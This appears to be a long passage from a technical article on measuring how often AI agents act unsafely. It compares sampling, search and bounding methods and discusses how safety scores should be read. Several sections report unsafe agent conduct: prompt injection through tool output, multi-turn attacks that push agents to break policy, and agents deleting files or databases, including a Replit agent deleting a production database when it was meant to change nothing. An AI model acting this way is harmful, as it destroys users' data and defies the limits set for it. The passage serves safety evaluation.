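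One remedy is to switch back to the original model after a set number of tokens, as Angell and colleagues do in some of their settings. Every later ratio is then exactly 1, so the weight stops changing. This should work well if the decision to misbehave comes early, as it often does when a model either refuses a request or starts to comply. It helps less if the agent first misbehaves late in a run, for example at its thirtieth tool call.

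Evaluators can check how unequal the observed weights are, but this can fail badly. In the email example, all the observed unsafe runs would normally be deletions with identical weights, so the sample would look ideal. Yang and colleagues make the same point about their own method, which monitors the weights while preparing the substitute.

### Events as rare as one in a billion

Yang and colleagues tested importance sampling on more than 300 events, some with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹. They used GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters, and a version of Gemma-2 with 2.6 billion. Most events were the appearance of a particular word in a text of up to 50 tokens.

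They chose such simple events because the true probabilities can be calculated. At each step of an ordinary run, the model's probabilities give the chance that the word comes next. Adding up these chances until the word appears or the text ends gives an unbiased estimate, even if the word never appears. Counting occurrences in ordinary runs would have been impractical, because estimating the probability of a one-in-a-billion event with a 10% relative error takes about 100 billion runs.

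For GPT-2 Small, importance sampling typically needed about 1,100 draws to estimate word events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in 50-token texts, compared with 92 million for plain sampling. Counting the work of preparing the substitute, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for events with probabilities below 10⁻⁷. The accuracy requirement was loose, as 95% of estimates had to be only within a factor of ten of the true probability. If an agent runs a million times a day and its true failure probability is 10⁻⁸, it will fail about once in 100 days, but an acceptable estimate could range from once in ten days to once in 1,000. That may still be accurate enough for deciding whether to release an agent.

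For more common events, preparing the substitute costs more than it saves. These are results for GPT-2 Small writing three given words in order within ten tokens:

| Probability of the event | Plain samples needed | Importance samples needed | Efficiency gain, including preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0026 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017 |
| 0.0001 | 28,999 | 256 | 0.42 |
| 0.00003 | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4 |
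| 0.0000013 | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35 |

A gain below 1 means that plain sampling was more efficient. For the most common event, it was about 60 times more efficient. The break-even point is an event probability somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 33,000, so an evaluator who wants to distinguish a score of 0.99 from one of 0.999 doesn't need this method.

To prepare for each word event, Yang and colleagues generated 38,400 texts before drawing the first sample that counted towards the estimate. If an agent completed that many ordinary runs without doing anything unsafe, the rule of three would already put an upper bound of 0.008% on its unsafe probability.

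It is unclear how well the gains would carry over to agents. On ten-token texts, Gemma-2 needed about four times as many draws as GPT-2 Small. Requiring three words in any order was harder than requiring them in a fixed order, because the substitute had to cover all six orders. An agent can usually cause the same damage in many more than six ways.

### Sampling only from the original model

Two other methods make rare events more frequent without a substitute model. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adapts a Markov-chain method from physics. The method starts with a complete output, cuts it at a random point and has the original model rewrite the rest. It then randomly keeps either the new version or the old one, favoring versions that score higher on the property of interest. Over many steps, the chain reaches rare outputs, and a final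 reweighting corrects for the preference for higher scores. The method requires the ability to restart the model from a partial output, but not access to its weights.

Dorman and colleagues tested the method on a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories. They looked at how hard a story is to read and how probable its text is, neither of which has much to do with safety. With roughly the same number of generated tokens, the chains reached events orders of magnitude rarer than direct sampling could. But some of the estimates for the rarest events changed by nearly 100% when the chains ran twice as long, so they trust only the order of magnitude of these estimates.

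The method works best if the property changes gradually, as readability does. An agent either deletes the database or doesn't, so a chain far from any deletion has no information about which changes would bring it closer to one. When Yang and colleagues ran the method on their word events, it never produced an event with a probability below about 10⁻⁵, even though they gave it more computing time than their own method.

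Weighted-ensemble sampling runs many copies of the agent in parallel and reallocates them between groups as they run. Suppose 100 copies of the file-tidying agent start together, each with a weight of 0.01. After the first step, 80 have listed the files and 20 have checked the disk space. Only the second group might delete anything, so the evaluator continues with 50 copies from each group. To keep the groups' total weights at 0.80 and 0.20, the evaluator gives each copy in the first group a weight of 0.016 and each copy in the second a weight of 0.004. About 60% of the second group, or 30 copies, delete the files, so the estimated probability of deletion is 30 × 0.004 = 0.12, which is correct. The standard error is about 2.8 percentage points, compared with 3.2 for plain sampling.

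Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) show in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that the estimate is unbiased however the evaluator forms the groups. Poor groups still make it less precise. In their main test, a small story-writing model produced a toxic story with a probability of about 0.000012. The best method grouped partial stories by the model's internal activity at first and by a toxicity score later, and was about twice as efficient as plain sampling. Using the toxicity score from the beginning needed more than twice as many samples as plain sampling, probably because it is hard to predict from a story's opening words how it will end.

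A factor of two is small next to the gains Yang and colleagues report, although their events were much rarer. Running a weighted ensemble of agents would also require saving the state of the environment at every checkpoint, so that each copy could continue with its own files and mailbox. The Markov-chain method has the same requirement. None of these experiments included an agent that uses tools.

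Samples from the original model can also be reused if the definition of unsafe behavior changes later. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after the sampling was finished, which raised the true probability from 0.004% to 0.029%. The weighted ensembles could reuse their old samples, and the better ones gave estimates within about 2% of the new value. Methods that had tuned their sampling to the original definition gave estimates about 60% too low, because they had rarely produced the milder stories that now counted. Plain runs are just as reusable, since an evaluator who has kept the full trajectories can relabel them under the judge's new rule without rerunning the agent.

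## Estimating the score by searching the tree of possible trajectories

Repeated runs mostly show what an agent does often. A search program can instead build the tree of possible trajectories branch by branch, read each branch's probability from the model, and have the judge label the resulting trajectories. Lin and colleagues wrote such a program, called BOA, and argue that evaluators should measure agent safety by search rather than sampling.

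### How BOA builds and scores the tree

BOA gives the model the task prompt and has it write several different continuations, each a chunk of four tokens. It then extends these with further chunks, up to ten at each point, to build a tree of possible outputs for the agent's first turn. Growing the tree one token at a time would allow finer control, but the judge would have to run so often that the search would time out before the agent finished a tool call.

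When a branch ends in a tool call, the environment carries out the call and BOA grows a new tree from the result. BOA explores the branches at one turn before moving to the next, and uses the judge's scores to guide the search within each turn. In the experiments, BOA had ten minutes per task.

The judge scores each finished trajectory. If the budget runs out before a branch is finished, BOA has the model continue from that point several times and averages the judge's scores for these continuations, called rollouts. BOA then gives each point higher in the tree the probability-weighted mean of its children's scores, as in the tree for the file-tidying agent. The score at the top is BOA's estimate.

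Rollouts are random samples, so BOA has sampling error too. In the experiments, it generated five rollouts per node. For a branch that is safe half the time, the average of five has a standard error of 22 percentage points. These errors partly cancel out in a tree with many branches, but not in a small one. The rollouts were also only 100 tokens long, while a single turn often takes hundreds. Some probably ended before the agent had done anything, but the judge, which comes from *Agent-SafetyBench*, is meant for complete interactions.

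Using the scores to guide the search can also introduce a bias. Suppose a branch is safe in half of its continuations. The program accepts the average of five rollouts if at least three are safe, and otherwise explores the whole branch and finds the correct score of 0.5. The expected score is 0.59, because the program corrects estimates that are too low but keeps those that are too high. BOA's rule is more complicated, but any search that explores branches more thoroughly when they seem unsafe will tend to overestimate safety in the same way.

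Ten chunks per point should cover most of the probability at that point. Yang and colleagues measured a branching factor of 1.31 for Llama-3.1-8B, so a four-token chunk has about three effective options (1.31⁴ ≈ 2.9). But the tree's total coverage shrinks with each chunk, so if the ten chunks cover 98% of the probability at every point, the tree covers only 36% of it after 200 tokens (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36).

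### Weighting trajectories or counting them

If BOA's published scores were plain shares of the explored trajectories, as the wording of Lin and colleagues suggests, they could be far from the weighted score that the definition calls for. Here is a possible search of the file-tidying agent's behavior:

| What the agent does | Total probability | Different wordings found |
|---|---|---|
| Lists the files, then archives the old ones or asks the user (safe) | 0.80 | 10 |
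| Deletes the old files (unsafe) | 0.12 | 24 |
| Compresses the largest files (safe) | 0.05 | 6 |

The weighted score is 0.85 ÷ 0.97 = 0.876. The unweighted share is 16 safe trajectories out of 40, or 0.40. If the search had split the same deletions into 84 wordings instead of 24, the unweighted share would have been 0.16. It therefore makes the agent look more dangerous when the search explores unsafe branches more thoroughly.

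Adding up the probabilities of the explored trajectories doesn't fully solve the problem, because the search may cover some branches better than others. Suppose it finds every trajectory under "checks the disk space" but only a quarter of the probability under "lists the files". The probabilities of the trajectories found then add up to 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 for the safe ones and 0.12 for the unsafe ones, which gives a score of 0.676. Averaging upwards through the tree avoids this error, because the "lists the files" branch keeps its full weight of 0.80 even if the search has explored little of it.

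BOA's algorithm weights scores by probability as it averages them up the tree, so the published scores are probably weighted. If they are simple counts instead, they understate how safe the agents are, by different amounts for different models.

### The cutoff in the definition and the cutoffs in the program

A trajectory belongs to the likely set if the probability of the whole trajectory is at least ε × L_n, where L_n is the average probability of the first n tokens. Lin and colleagues say that BOA uses this test to prune branches between turns, but their pseudocode uses two different tests. Within a turn, it skips any chunk whose "weight" is below ε. Between turns, it samples K safe trajectories, divides the probability of each by the total for all K, and continues only those whose share is at least ε.

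This can matter a lot for the hypothetical 50-token agent, which at each token makes its main choice with probability 0.9 or one of ten alternatives with probability 0.01 each. With ε at 0.0001, the definition keeps every trajectory with up to three alternatives. If "weight" means the probability of the chunk given the text before it, the program drops a trajectory that has two alternatives in the same chunk, because that chunk's probability is 0.9² × 0.01² = 0.000081. But it keeps a trajectory with one alternative in each of 12 chunks, even though that trajectory's probability is 1.8 × 10⁻²⁶, far below the defined cutoff of 2.8 × 10⁻⁹.

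"Weight" could also mean the probability of everything since the start of the turn, but the test would then be a fixed cutoff, which the definition was supposed to avoid. At a branching factor of 1.31, the probability of a typical output falls below 0.0001 after about 34 tokens.

The test between turns depends on which trajectories are in the sample. For the same agent, a trajectory with two alternatives is 729,000 times as likely as a typical one with five. If the sample contains a trajectory with two alternatives, the share of every typical trajectory is below 0.0001, so the program drops them all and starts the next turn only from the agent's more predictable outputs. A random sample of ten has about a 70% chance of containing at least one trajectory with two or fewer alternatives.

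Lin and colleagues don't report the values of ε and K in their experiments, so readers can't work out which trajectories the scores cover.

### Results for four open-weight models

To choose their tasks, Lin and colleagues ran all four models on the whole of Agent-SafetyBench with greedy decoding. They sorted the tasks by whether all, none or only some of the models handled them safely. They then drew two all-safe tasks, one all-unsafe task and three mixed tasks from each of eight risk categories. They give the total as 72, but six tasks in each of eight categories makes 48. One of these numbers must be wrong, so the composition of the test set is uncertain.

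Qwen2.5-32B had the highest mean score, 0.53, followed by Llama-3.1-70B with 0.52. These averages depend heavily on the choice of tasks. Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.88 on the all-safe tasks. If those were a third of the set, as in the sampling plan, it must have averaged about 0.34 on the others. It would have scored 0.61 if half the tasks had been all-safe.

The 0.88 is the most interesting of these results, because the usual single greedy run would have given Llama-3.1-70B a perfect record on the same tasks. It suggests that about an eighth of the model's likely behavior on them is unsafe, though some of that may be due to judge error. A judge that flags 12% of safe trajectories would give a perfectly safe agent a score of 0.88. The greedy runs can't reveal such false alarms here, because this set of tasks excludes any with a flagged greedy run.

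Lin and colleagues report no confidence intervals. If scores varied across tasks with a standard deviation of 0.4, each overall mean would have a standard error of about 0.05, so 0.53 and 0.52 are effectively the same. On the mixed tasks, the gap between Qwen2.5-32B (0.55) and Llama-3.1-8B (0.18) is convincing even if there were only 24 such tasks.

A second experiment tested defenses against prompt injection, in which text planted in a tool's output tries to give the agent new instructions. Both defenses add text to the prompt. The "instructional" one tells the agent specifically not to trust instructions from outside, and the "sandwich" one contains general safety rules. The scores are means over seven cases:

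| Model | No defense | Instructional | Sandwich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.396 | 0.825 | 0.327 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.423 | 0.925 | 0.909 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.803 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.812 | 0.939 | 0.876 |

With seven cases, one case going from fully unsafe to fully safe raises the mean by 0.14. The improvement from 0.396 to 0.825 equals three such changes, so the instructional defense probably does help Llama-3.1-8B. The drop to 0.327 with the sandwich defense equals half of one. Lin and colleagues take this drop as a sign that general safety rules can backfire in small models, but a different outcome in one case could produce it.

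### How much searching the scores rest on

| Model | Tokens per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92,900 | 358 s |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 6,700 | 122 s |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12,800 | 139 s |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1,100 | 190 s |

Lin and colleagues say that for most models, BOA takes as much computation as 10 to 20 ordinary samples. If 6,700 tokens correspond to ten samples and 12,800 to twenty, a sample takes about 650 tokens. For Llama-3.1-70B, BOA generated 1,100 tokens per task, which is less than two samples' worth. Scoring a node takes five rollouts of 100 tokens each, so unless many of them stopped early, BOA could score only about two nodes per task. The mean over all the tasks can still be informative, as it can in a benchmark with one run per task, but the scores for single tasks must be very rough.

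The average search for Llama-3.1-70B took 190 of the 600 seconds available, so at most a third of the tasks used the full ten minutes. Most searches must have ended because the program had pruned everything else or reached some other limit, so the missing value of ε matters even more.

Llama-3.1-8B used 84 times as many tokens as Llama-3.1-70B because it kept making invalid tool calls and retrying them, and each retry added branches. In the original *Agent-SafetyBench* tests, invalid outputs typically affected less than 1% of cases, and the evaluators reran those at temperature 1. BOA therefore searched most thoroughly where the model made the most invalid calls, which isn't necessarily where it was most dangerous. If the scores are simple counts, the extra searching alone could have lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score.

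With the same number of tokens, plain sampling would have produced about 143 runs per task for Llama-3.1-8B and 20 for Qwen2.5-32B, with standard errors of at most 4 and 11 percentage points respectively. Whether BOA did better is unknown, because the only baseline is one greedy run per task. Lin and colleagues state that BOA finds unsafe trajectories that sampled evaluations miss, but they didn't run a sampled evaluation of agents. Their evidence comes from an earlier version for single answers. On all eight models tested, it found a harmful answer to more prompts than plain sampling did with the same number of tokens. That result supports using search to find examples of unsafe behavior, but it provides little evidence about how accurately search measures their total probability.

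### A lower bound from an incomplete search

A search that covers only a tiny part of the tree can still give a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of unsafe text. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) add up the probabilities of every point where their search found unsafe text, and this total can never exceed the true probability.

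The proof is short. Let h₁, h₂, … be the points where the judge labels the text so far unsafe, and let the search stop extending a branch as soon as it reaches such a point. The probability P(h) of each point is the product of the token probabilities on the path to it, which is the chance that a run passes through it. No run can pass through two of these points, because the search never continues beyond one, so their probabilities can be added. If everything that starts with unsafe text is itself unsafe, each of these runs ends up unsafe. The runs through h₁, h₂, … are then some of the agent's unsafe runs, though perhaps not all of them, and therefore

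P(h₁) + P(h₂) + … ≤ unsafe probability

The proof holds however the search chooses its branches, so the lower bound is valid even when a bad strategy leaves it far below the true probability. If a search of the file-tidying agent finds only the deletion, the unsafe probability is at least 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12. Extending the search never lowers this bound. A confidence interval from sampling can move up or down as samples are added, and Nazeri and colleagues show one that jumps each time a harmful sample turns up.

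Engineers who check probabilistic systems have long used the same reasoning. They can refute the claim that a network delivers every message with probability at least 0.99 by listing failing executions whose total probability is above 0.01. Andrés and colleagues call such a list a counterexample.

The proof assumes that later text can't undo the harm. This is true for a judge that checks for forbidden words, since a word stays in the output once the model has written it. Most of the judges in the experiments by Nazeri and colleagues are of this kind. The assumption also holds for an agent that has permanently deleted the only copy of a file. It fails if the judge checks only the final state and the agent restores a deleted folder from a backup in the next turn. Such a judge needs the complete run, so only finished unsafe trajectories can count towards the bound.

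Nazeri and colleagues compared their search with ordinary sampling in seven experiments. Each experiment gave one request to one of three open-weight models, with ten combinations of temperature and top-k. Each method could generate about 1,000 tokens. In five of the experiments, sampling found no harmful output in any setting, so its 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals started at zero, with upper ends between 3.8% and 28.4%. The search found a lower bound above zero in 48 of those 50 settings, but the highest was 1.3 in a million.

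Sampling did find harmful outputs in some settings of the other two experiments. In one, at temperature 1.0, 8.6% of the samples were harmful, with an interval from 2.4% to 20.7%. The search gave a lower bound of 4 in a billion. Both results can be true, but the lower end of the sampling interval is about six million times higher. Someone deciding whether to deploy this model would learn almost nothing from the guaranteed bound except that harmful outputs exist, which the samples had already shown.

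### Bounds on both sides

A lower bound on the probability of unsafe behavior can show that a model is dangerous but never that it is safe. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes both lower and upper bounds on the probability of a safe answer. Its program always extends the most probable unfinished text, and the judge labels complete answers. As in the bound by Spieker and colleagues, the gap between the two bounds is the probability of everything the search has left unresolved.

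In the worked example, a small model has to list the files in a folder, and any answer that contains certain dangerous commands is unsafe. After eight forward passes (each computes next-token probabilities once), the program has narrowed the chance of a safe answer to between 0.58 and 0.91. The program doesn't need to assume that harm is permanent, but it can save work when it is. If it labels an answer unsafe as soon as one of these commands appears, it needs only five passes and the upper limit falls to 0.83.

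Wadhwa and colleagues prove that always extending the most probable unfinished text resolves every text above a given probability in the fewest possible passes. A text can't be more probable than its own beginning, so any method must extend every unfinished text above the threshold, and this one extends only those. They also tried a rule that favored branches where violations had already been found. It took 1.3 to 1.7 times as many passes to finish, which suggests that steering a search towards unsafe behavior is a poor way to measure how common that behavior is.

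BEAVER also did better than the method of Nazeri and colleagues in a test by Wadhwa and colleagues, who wrote their own version of that method and gave it the same budget that BEAVER had used on each prompt. On 50 prompts designed to provoke toxic answers from Gemma-3-12B, BEAVER proved for 47 that the chance of a safe answer was below 90%, while the other method proved this for 20.

Wadhwa and colleagues also report a large advantage over sampling. On 300 such prompts for Llama-3.3-70B, BEAVER proved that 279 were below the 90% threshold, using an average of 511 passes per prompt. The sampling method proved it for 34 and used 2,328 passes. However, that method adds up the exact probabilities of the different answers it has drawn, so a repeated answer adds nothing. Ordinary sampling instead uses the share of answers that are unsafe. Sixteen answers of 32 tokens take 512 passes, about the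 same as BEAVER. If eight of them were toxic, the model would almost certainly be below the threshold, because a model with a 10% chance of a toxic answer would produce that many only about once in 16,000 tries. This result would not be certain, as BEAVER's is, but the difference in the number of passes comes mostly from requiring certainty.

The decoding rule greatly affects how well the search works. For Qwen3-4B completing code, the average gap between the limits was 0.248 after about 1,130 passes at temperature 1. It was 0.011 after about 300 passes at temperature 0.7, top-p 0.8 and top-k 20. The latter settings are the defaults for the Qwen2.5 models that Lin and colleagues tested, so searching an agent's real configuration may be much easier than searching the model's full distribution.

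But the answers in these experiments were at most 16 or 32 tokens long, and the difficulty grows quickly with length. Even then, lowering the probability threshold from 0.01 to 0.0001 for the code task took 28 times as many passes and reduced the gap only from 0.393 to 0.153. Varied wording is also a problem. In one test, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking reasoned about toxic requests and decided to refuse in 301 cases. BEAVER could prove that the answer would be safe in only one, because a refusal has many possible wordings and each was below the threshold. The search would leave nearly all of the probability unresolved for an agent that plans, calls tools and writes several hundred tokens per turn.

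### When to search and when to sample

Engineers who test aircraft and self-driving cars distinguish between three tasks. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) lists them as finding a failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Search is a natural choice for the first two, but computing a safety score requires the third.

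Lin and colleagues object that random sampling is inefficient because it concentrates on the most probable sequences. This is a fair criticism if the goal is to find rare failures. A branch that leads to a deletion once in 2,000 runs will probably not show up in 100 runs, but a search may find it quickly and can then report the exact steps and their probability, which a developer can use to fix the agent. Concentrating on probable behavior helps when estimating the score, however, because the score gives that behavior more weight. If the likely set covers nearly everything the agent does, an unsafe trajectory with a probability of one in a million can lower the score by only about one in a million.

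Search does worst when a large risk is spread over many unsafe trajectories that are each rare. In an earlier example, an agent deletes the user's files in 40% of runs but words its reasoning in about a million equally likely ways. To prove that the unsafe probability is at least 20%, a search would have to list more than 500,000 unsafe trajectories. Ten random runs would include at least one deletion 99.4% of the time, and a few hundred would give a good estimate of the unsafe probability.

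Search also requires much more access than sampling. The evaluator needs the probability of every token and has to restore the agent's files, mailbox or database at every point where the tree branches, while sampling needs only the agent's output. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, show that even rare-event methods can work without token probabilities, using one on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their method raises its threshold in steps and multiplies the probabilities of the steps. If a tenth of prompts lead to answers above a certain length, and a tenth of those lead to answers above a greater length, the probability of the longer answers is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The method produced an estimate with as few as 200 evaluations. But they measured excessive length or repetition, and because they used greedy decoding, the randomness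 came from artificially generated prompts. The method would have to change before it could measure how one agent varies on one task.

Search doesn't examine the same output twice, and sampling can be made to avoid repeats too. When Wadhwa and colleagues tested whether models would reveal private email addresses, their sampling method needed 13 times as many passes as BEAVER because it kept drawing the same few addresses. *Incremental Sampling Without Replacement for Sequence Models* (2020) describes how to draw sequences without repeats and still get an unbiased estimate. This would help with short outputs, but an agent's long trajectories hardly ever repeat anyway.

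An evaluator can also search first and then sample whatever is left. Suppose a search finds that 62% of the probability is safe and 8% is unsafe, leaving 30% in unfinished branches. The evaluator then samples 100 continuations, each time picking an unfinished branch at random in proportion to its probability and letting the agent run from there to the end. If 20 of the continuations are unsafe, the estimated unsafe probability is 8% + 30% × 20% = 14%, with a standard error of 1.2 percentage points. With 100 ordinary runs, the standard error would be 3.5 points.

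BOA already has most of what this requires, since it uses rollouts to score unfinished branches. It would have to keep the probability it now prunes, run each rollout to the end, and draw fresh rollouts after the search so that the steering can't bias them. How much this improves on plain sampling depends on how much of the probability the search can resolve. For an agent that writes hundreds of tokens per turn, that may be very little, in which case running the agent from the start each time would work just as well.

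## Reading a score and comparing agents

A safety score describes one run of one agent on one task. A company that uses an agent will run it many times on many tasks, and usually has several agents to choose from.

### From one run to a thousand

For k independent runs that are each safe with probability S,

chance of at least one unsafe run = 1 − S^k

In this formula, S has to cover all of the agent's behavior. If the score has a likelihood cutoff, the formula needs the bounds on the overall chance of a safe run instead of S.

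| Chance that a run is safe | 10 runs | 100 runs | 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.999 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.9999 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

An agent with a score of 0.999 will probably do something unsafe within 1,000 runs. A company that wants a 95% chance of no unsafe run in 1,000 needs a score of at least 0.95^(1/1000), or about 0.99995. That score allows one unsafe run in about 19,500. By the rule of three, the company would need about 58,000 test runs, all of them safe, to demonstrate it.

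The expected number of unsafe runs among k runs of an agent with score S is k × (1 − S), which is 1 for a score of 0.999 and 1,000 runs. This holds even if the runs aren't independent, because dependence only changes how the unsafe runs are spread out.

### When runs are not independent

Suppose an agent is unsafe in 10% of runs on one task in every hundred, and never unsafe on the others. Its average score is 0.999. Among users who each repeat a single task 1,000 times, 99% will never see an unsafe run and 1% will see about a hundred. The formula gives a 63% chance of at least one unsafe run, which is wrong for all of them. For someone who runs 1,000 different tasks once each, about ten will be risky, and the chance of at least one unsafe run is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, which is close to the formula's result.

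Measured failure rates show the same concentration of risk. In *BLINDSPOT*, Asif, Amiri and colleagues (2026) had a second model play a user who tries over many turns to get an agent to break a workplace policy. They combined 22 kinds of attack with 35 scenarios and repeated each valid combination up to ten times. The table gives the share of combinations with at least one unsafe run. The last column shows what the ten-run figure would be if every combination had the average single-run risk.

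| Model | 1 run | 3 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs | 10 runs at equal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3% | 6% | 8% | 11% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5% | 10% | 14% | 18% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 23% | 35% | 42% | 51% | 93% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 59% | 74% | 81% | 87% | over 99.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's numbers are roughly what we would expect if 11% of the combinations each had a 27% risk and the rest had none, which would give 3%, 7%, 9% and 11%. If ten runs are enough to identify that small group, a developer could remove most of the measured risk by fixing it.

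Independence also fails when an attacker learns from the agent's replies. GPT-4o was unsafe in 11% of attacks when the simulated user could not see its replies, and in 22% when the user could. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rate rose from 1% to 4%. Of the attacks that GPT-4o initially refused, 27% later succeeded. Repeating a fixed prompt and applying the formula will therefore understate the risk from a persistent attacker.

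Runs can also affect each other directly. An agent that loosens the permissions on a shared folder in one run makes a leak more likely in every later run.

### What an average over tasks hides

An "even" agent that is safe half the time on every task has the same average score as a "split" agent that is always safe on half of the tasks and never safe on the others.

| Measure | Even agent | Split agent |
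|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tasks safe in all five runs | 3% | 50% |
| Tasks with at least one unsafe run in five | 97% | 50% |
| Tasks with at least one safe run in five | 97% | 50% |
| Score on the worst task | 0.5 | 0 |

The split agent suits a company that can find and avoid its bad tasks, but the even agent looks better on the worst task.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines a consistency measure that separates the two agents. If p is the share of successful runs on a task, consistency is (2p − 1)², averaged over all tasks. When p is the share of safe runs instead, the even agent gets 0 and the split agent gets 1. With only five runs per task, chance would raise the even agent's measured value to about 0.2. An agent that is unsafe every time also gets 1, so consistency is only useful alongside the mean.

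The share of tasks that are safe in all k runs lies between the mean raised to the power k, when every task has the same score, and the mean itself, when every task scores 0 or 1. In *AeroCopilotBench*, qwen3.7-max and gemini-3.5-flash both had a mean of about 0.59, so their all-three-runs rates could have been anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.59. The actual rates were 0.507 for qwen3.7-max and 0.425 for gemini-3.5-flash. More of qwen3.7-max's failures were on tasks that it failed every time. A run fails if the model breaks a safety rule or doesn't finish the procedure, and most of the failures were unfinished procedures.

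The calculation can also be reversed to find limits on the share of safe attempts, which Li and colleagues don't give for BARC-Bench. DeepSeek V4-Pro was safe on all five attempts for 9.1% of the tasks and had mixed results on 42.7%. A task with mixed results had between one and four safe attempts, so DeepSeek's overall share lies between 0.091 + 0.427 × 0.2 = 0.18 and 0.091 + 0.427 × 0.8 = 0.43. The same calculation for Gemini 3.8 Flash gives 0.28 to 0.42. Gemini was clearly more consistent, but the ranges overlap, so either model could be safer on average.

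An agent can also be safer at some kinds of work than others, which an overall rate doesn't show. On BARC-Bench requests that didn't conflict with a safety boundary, GPT-6 Astra was safe on all five attempts for 96.4% of the tasks that involved files but only 65.6% of those that involved messages, tickets or calendars. A company could reasonably let it organize folders without review but still check the emails it writes.

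### Which number for which decision

The mean score is the right number for predicting how many unsafe runs a mixed workload will produce, if the workload resembles the test tasks. An insurer needs this number, and so does a team deciding how many reviewers to hire.

The all-k-safe rate is better for deciding how much work an agent can do unattended. The number of runs, k, should match the real use, so k should be 52 for a report that the agent writes every week for a year. Few evaluators can run each task that many times, and extrapolating from five runs would require assuming that every task has about the average risk, which the *BLINDSPOT* results contradict.

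The any-failure rate is 1 minus the all-k-safe rate. It suits security teams, who want to know how many weaknesses an attacker could find by trying repeatedly. The share of tasks with at least one safe run matters only if someone can pick a safe run before any run takes effect, as when an agent writes five drafts and a person sends one.

The score on the worst task matters when a single type of failure is unacceptable or when an attacker can choose the task. But the lowest observed score is usually too low, because it partly reflects bad luck. If an agent had a true score of 0.9 on each of 100 tasks and ran ten times on each, there would be a 72% chance that at least one task had four or more unsafe runs. The evaluator should rerun the worst tasks and use only the new runs to estimate their scores.

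Suppose 14 of 16 runs on a task are safe, and we want to estimate the all-k-safe rate for k = 5. Raising the observed share to the fifth power gives 0.875⁵ = 0.51, but this method overestimates the rate on average. *OpenGameEval* (Turkel, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of game-development tasks, instead calculates the chance that five attempts drawn from the 16 all succeed. There are 4,368 ways to choose five runs from 16 and 2,002 ways to choose five from the 14 safe ones, so the estimate is 2,002 ÷ 4,368 = 0.46.

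### Deleting a database and sending a rude email

A 1% chance of deleting a company's database and a 1% chance of sending a rude email both give a score of 0.99, because the judge only labels runs as safe or unsafe. The obvious alternative is expected harm. If h(r) is the harm done by trajectory r, then

expected harm = sum of P(r) × h(r) over all r

If the deletion costs $500,000 and the email costs $50, the expected harm per run is $5,000 for one agent and 50 cents for the other.

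The difficulty is assigning a value to each harm, because a leaked medical record or a colleague's humiliation has no market price. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) multiplies the probability of a harmful action by its severity and by its "blast radius", or how widely the harm is felt. But it treats harm as a list of separate quantities chosen by whoever deploys the agent, and keeps reversible and irreversible harm apart.

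Rabanser and colleagues use a single scale, with weights of 0.25 for a low-severity violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a high one. They multiply the probability of a violation by the average weight of the violations and subtract the result from 1. An agent with low-severity violations in 4% of runs gets 0.99, and so does an agent with high-severity violations in 1% of runs. Giving them the same score is fair only if a high-severity violation is exactly four times as bad as a low-severity one. If it were 100 times as bad, the first agent would get 0.9996 and the second would still get 0.99. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score so that good results elsewhere can't hide rare, severe harm.

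The harm from a mistake also depends on the system where the agent makes it. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, ran small open-weight models on hazardous tasks in nine database systems. With default settings, agents permanently destroyed protected data in 15% of trials on MySQL and SQLite, but in none of 432 trials on Apache Cassandra, which saves a snapshot before it empties or drops a table. The test setup explains part of the gap, because more than half of the losses affected only a backup copy, and the researchers had cleared the MySQL log that might have allowed recovery. Loss rates for original data alone ranged from zero on Cassandra to 11% on Valkey, another of the nine systems.

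The harm from real incidents is just as hard to quantify. Kaya and colleagues describe how a Replit agent deleted a company's production database in July 2025, at a time when it was supposed to change nothing. The platform's rollback feature restored the data. An evaluator could measure the harm as the value of the database or as a few hours of lost work, depending on whether they assume the data can be recovered.

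Even with agreed prices, expected harm is harder to estimate than the unweighted score. Suppose an agent has a one-in-10,000 chance per run of causing $1 million in damage, so its expected harm is $100 per run. In 1,000 test runs, the accident has a 90% chance of never happening, which would make the estimate zero. If it does happen, the estimate is at least $1,000.

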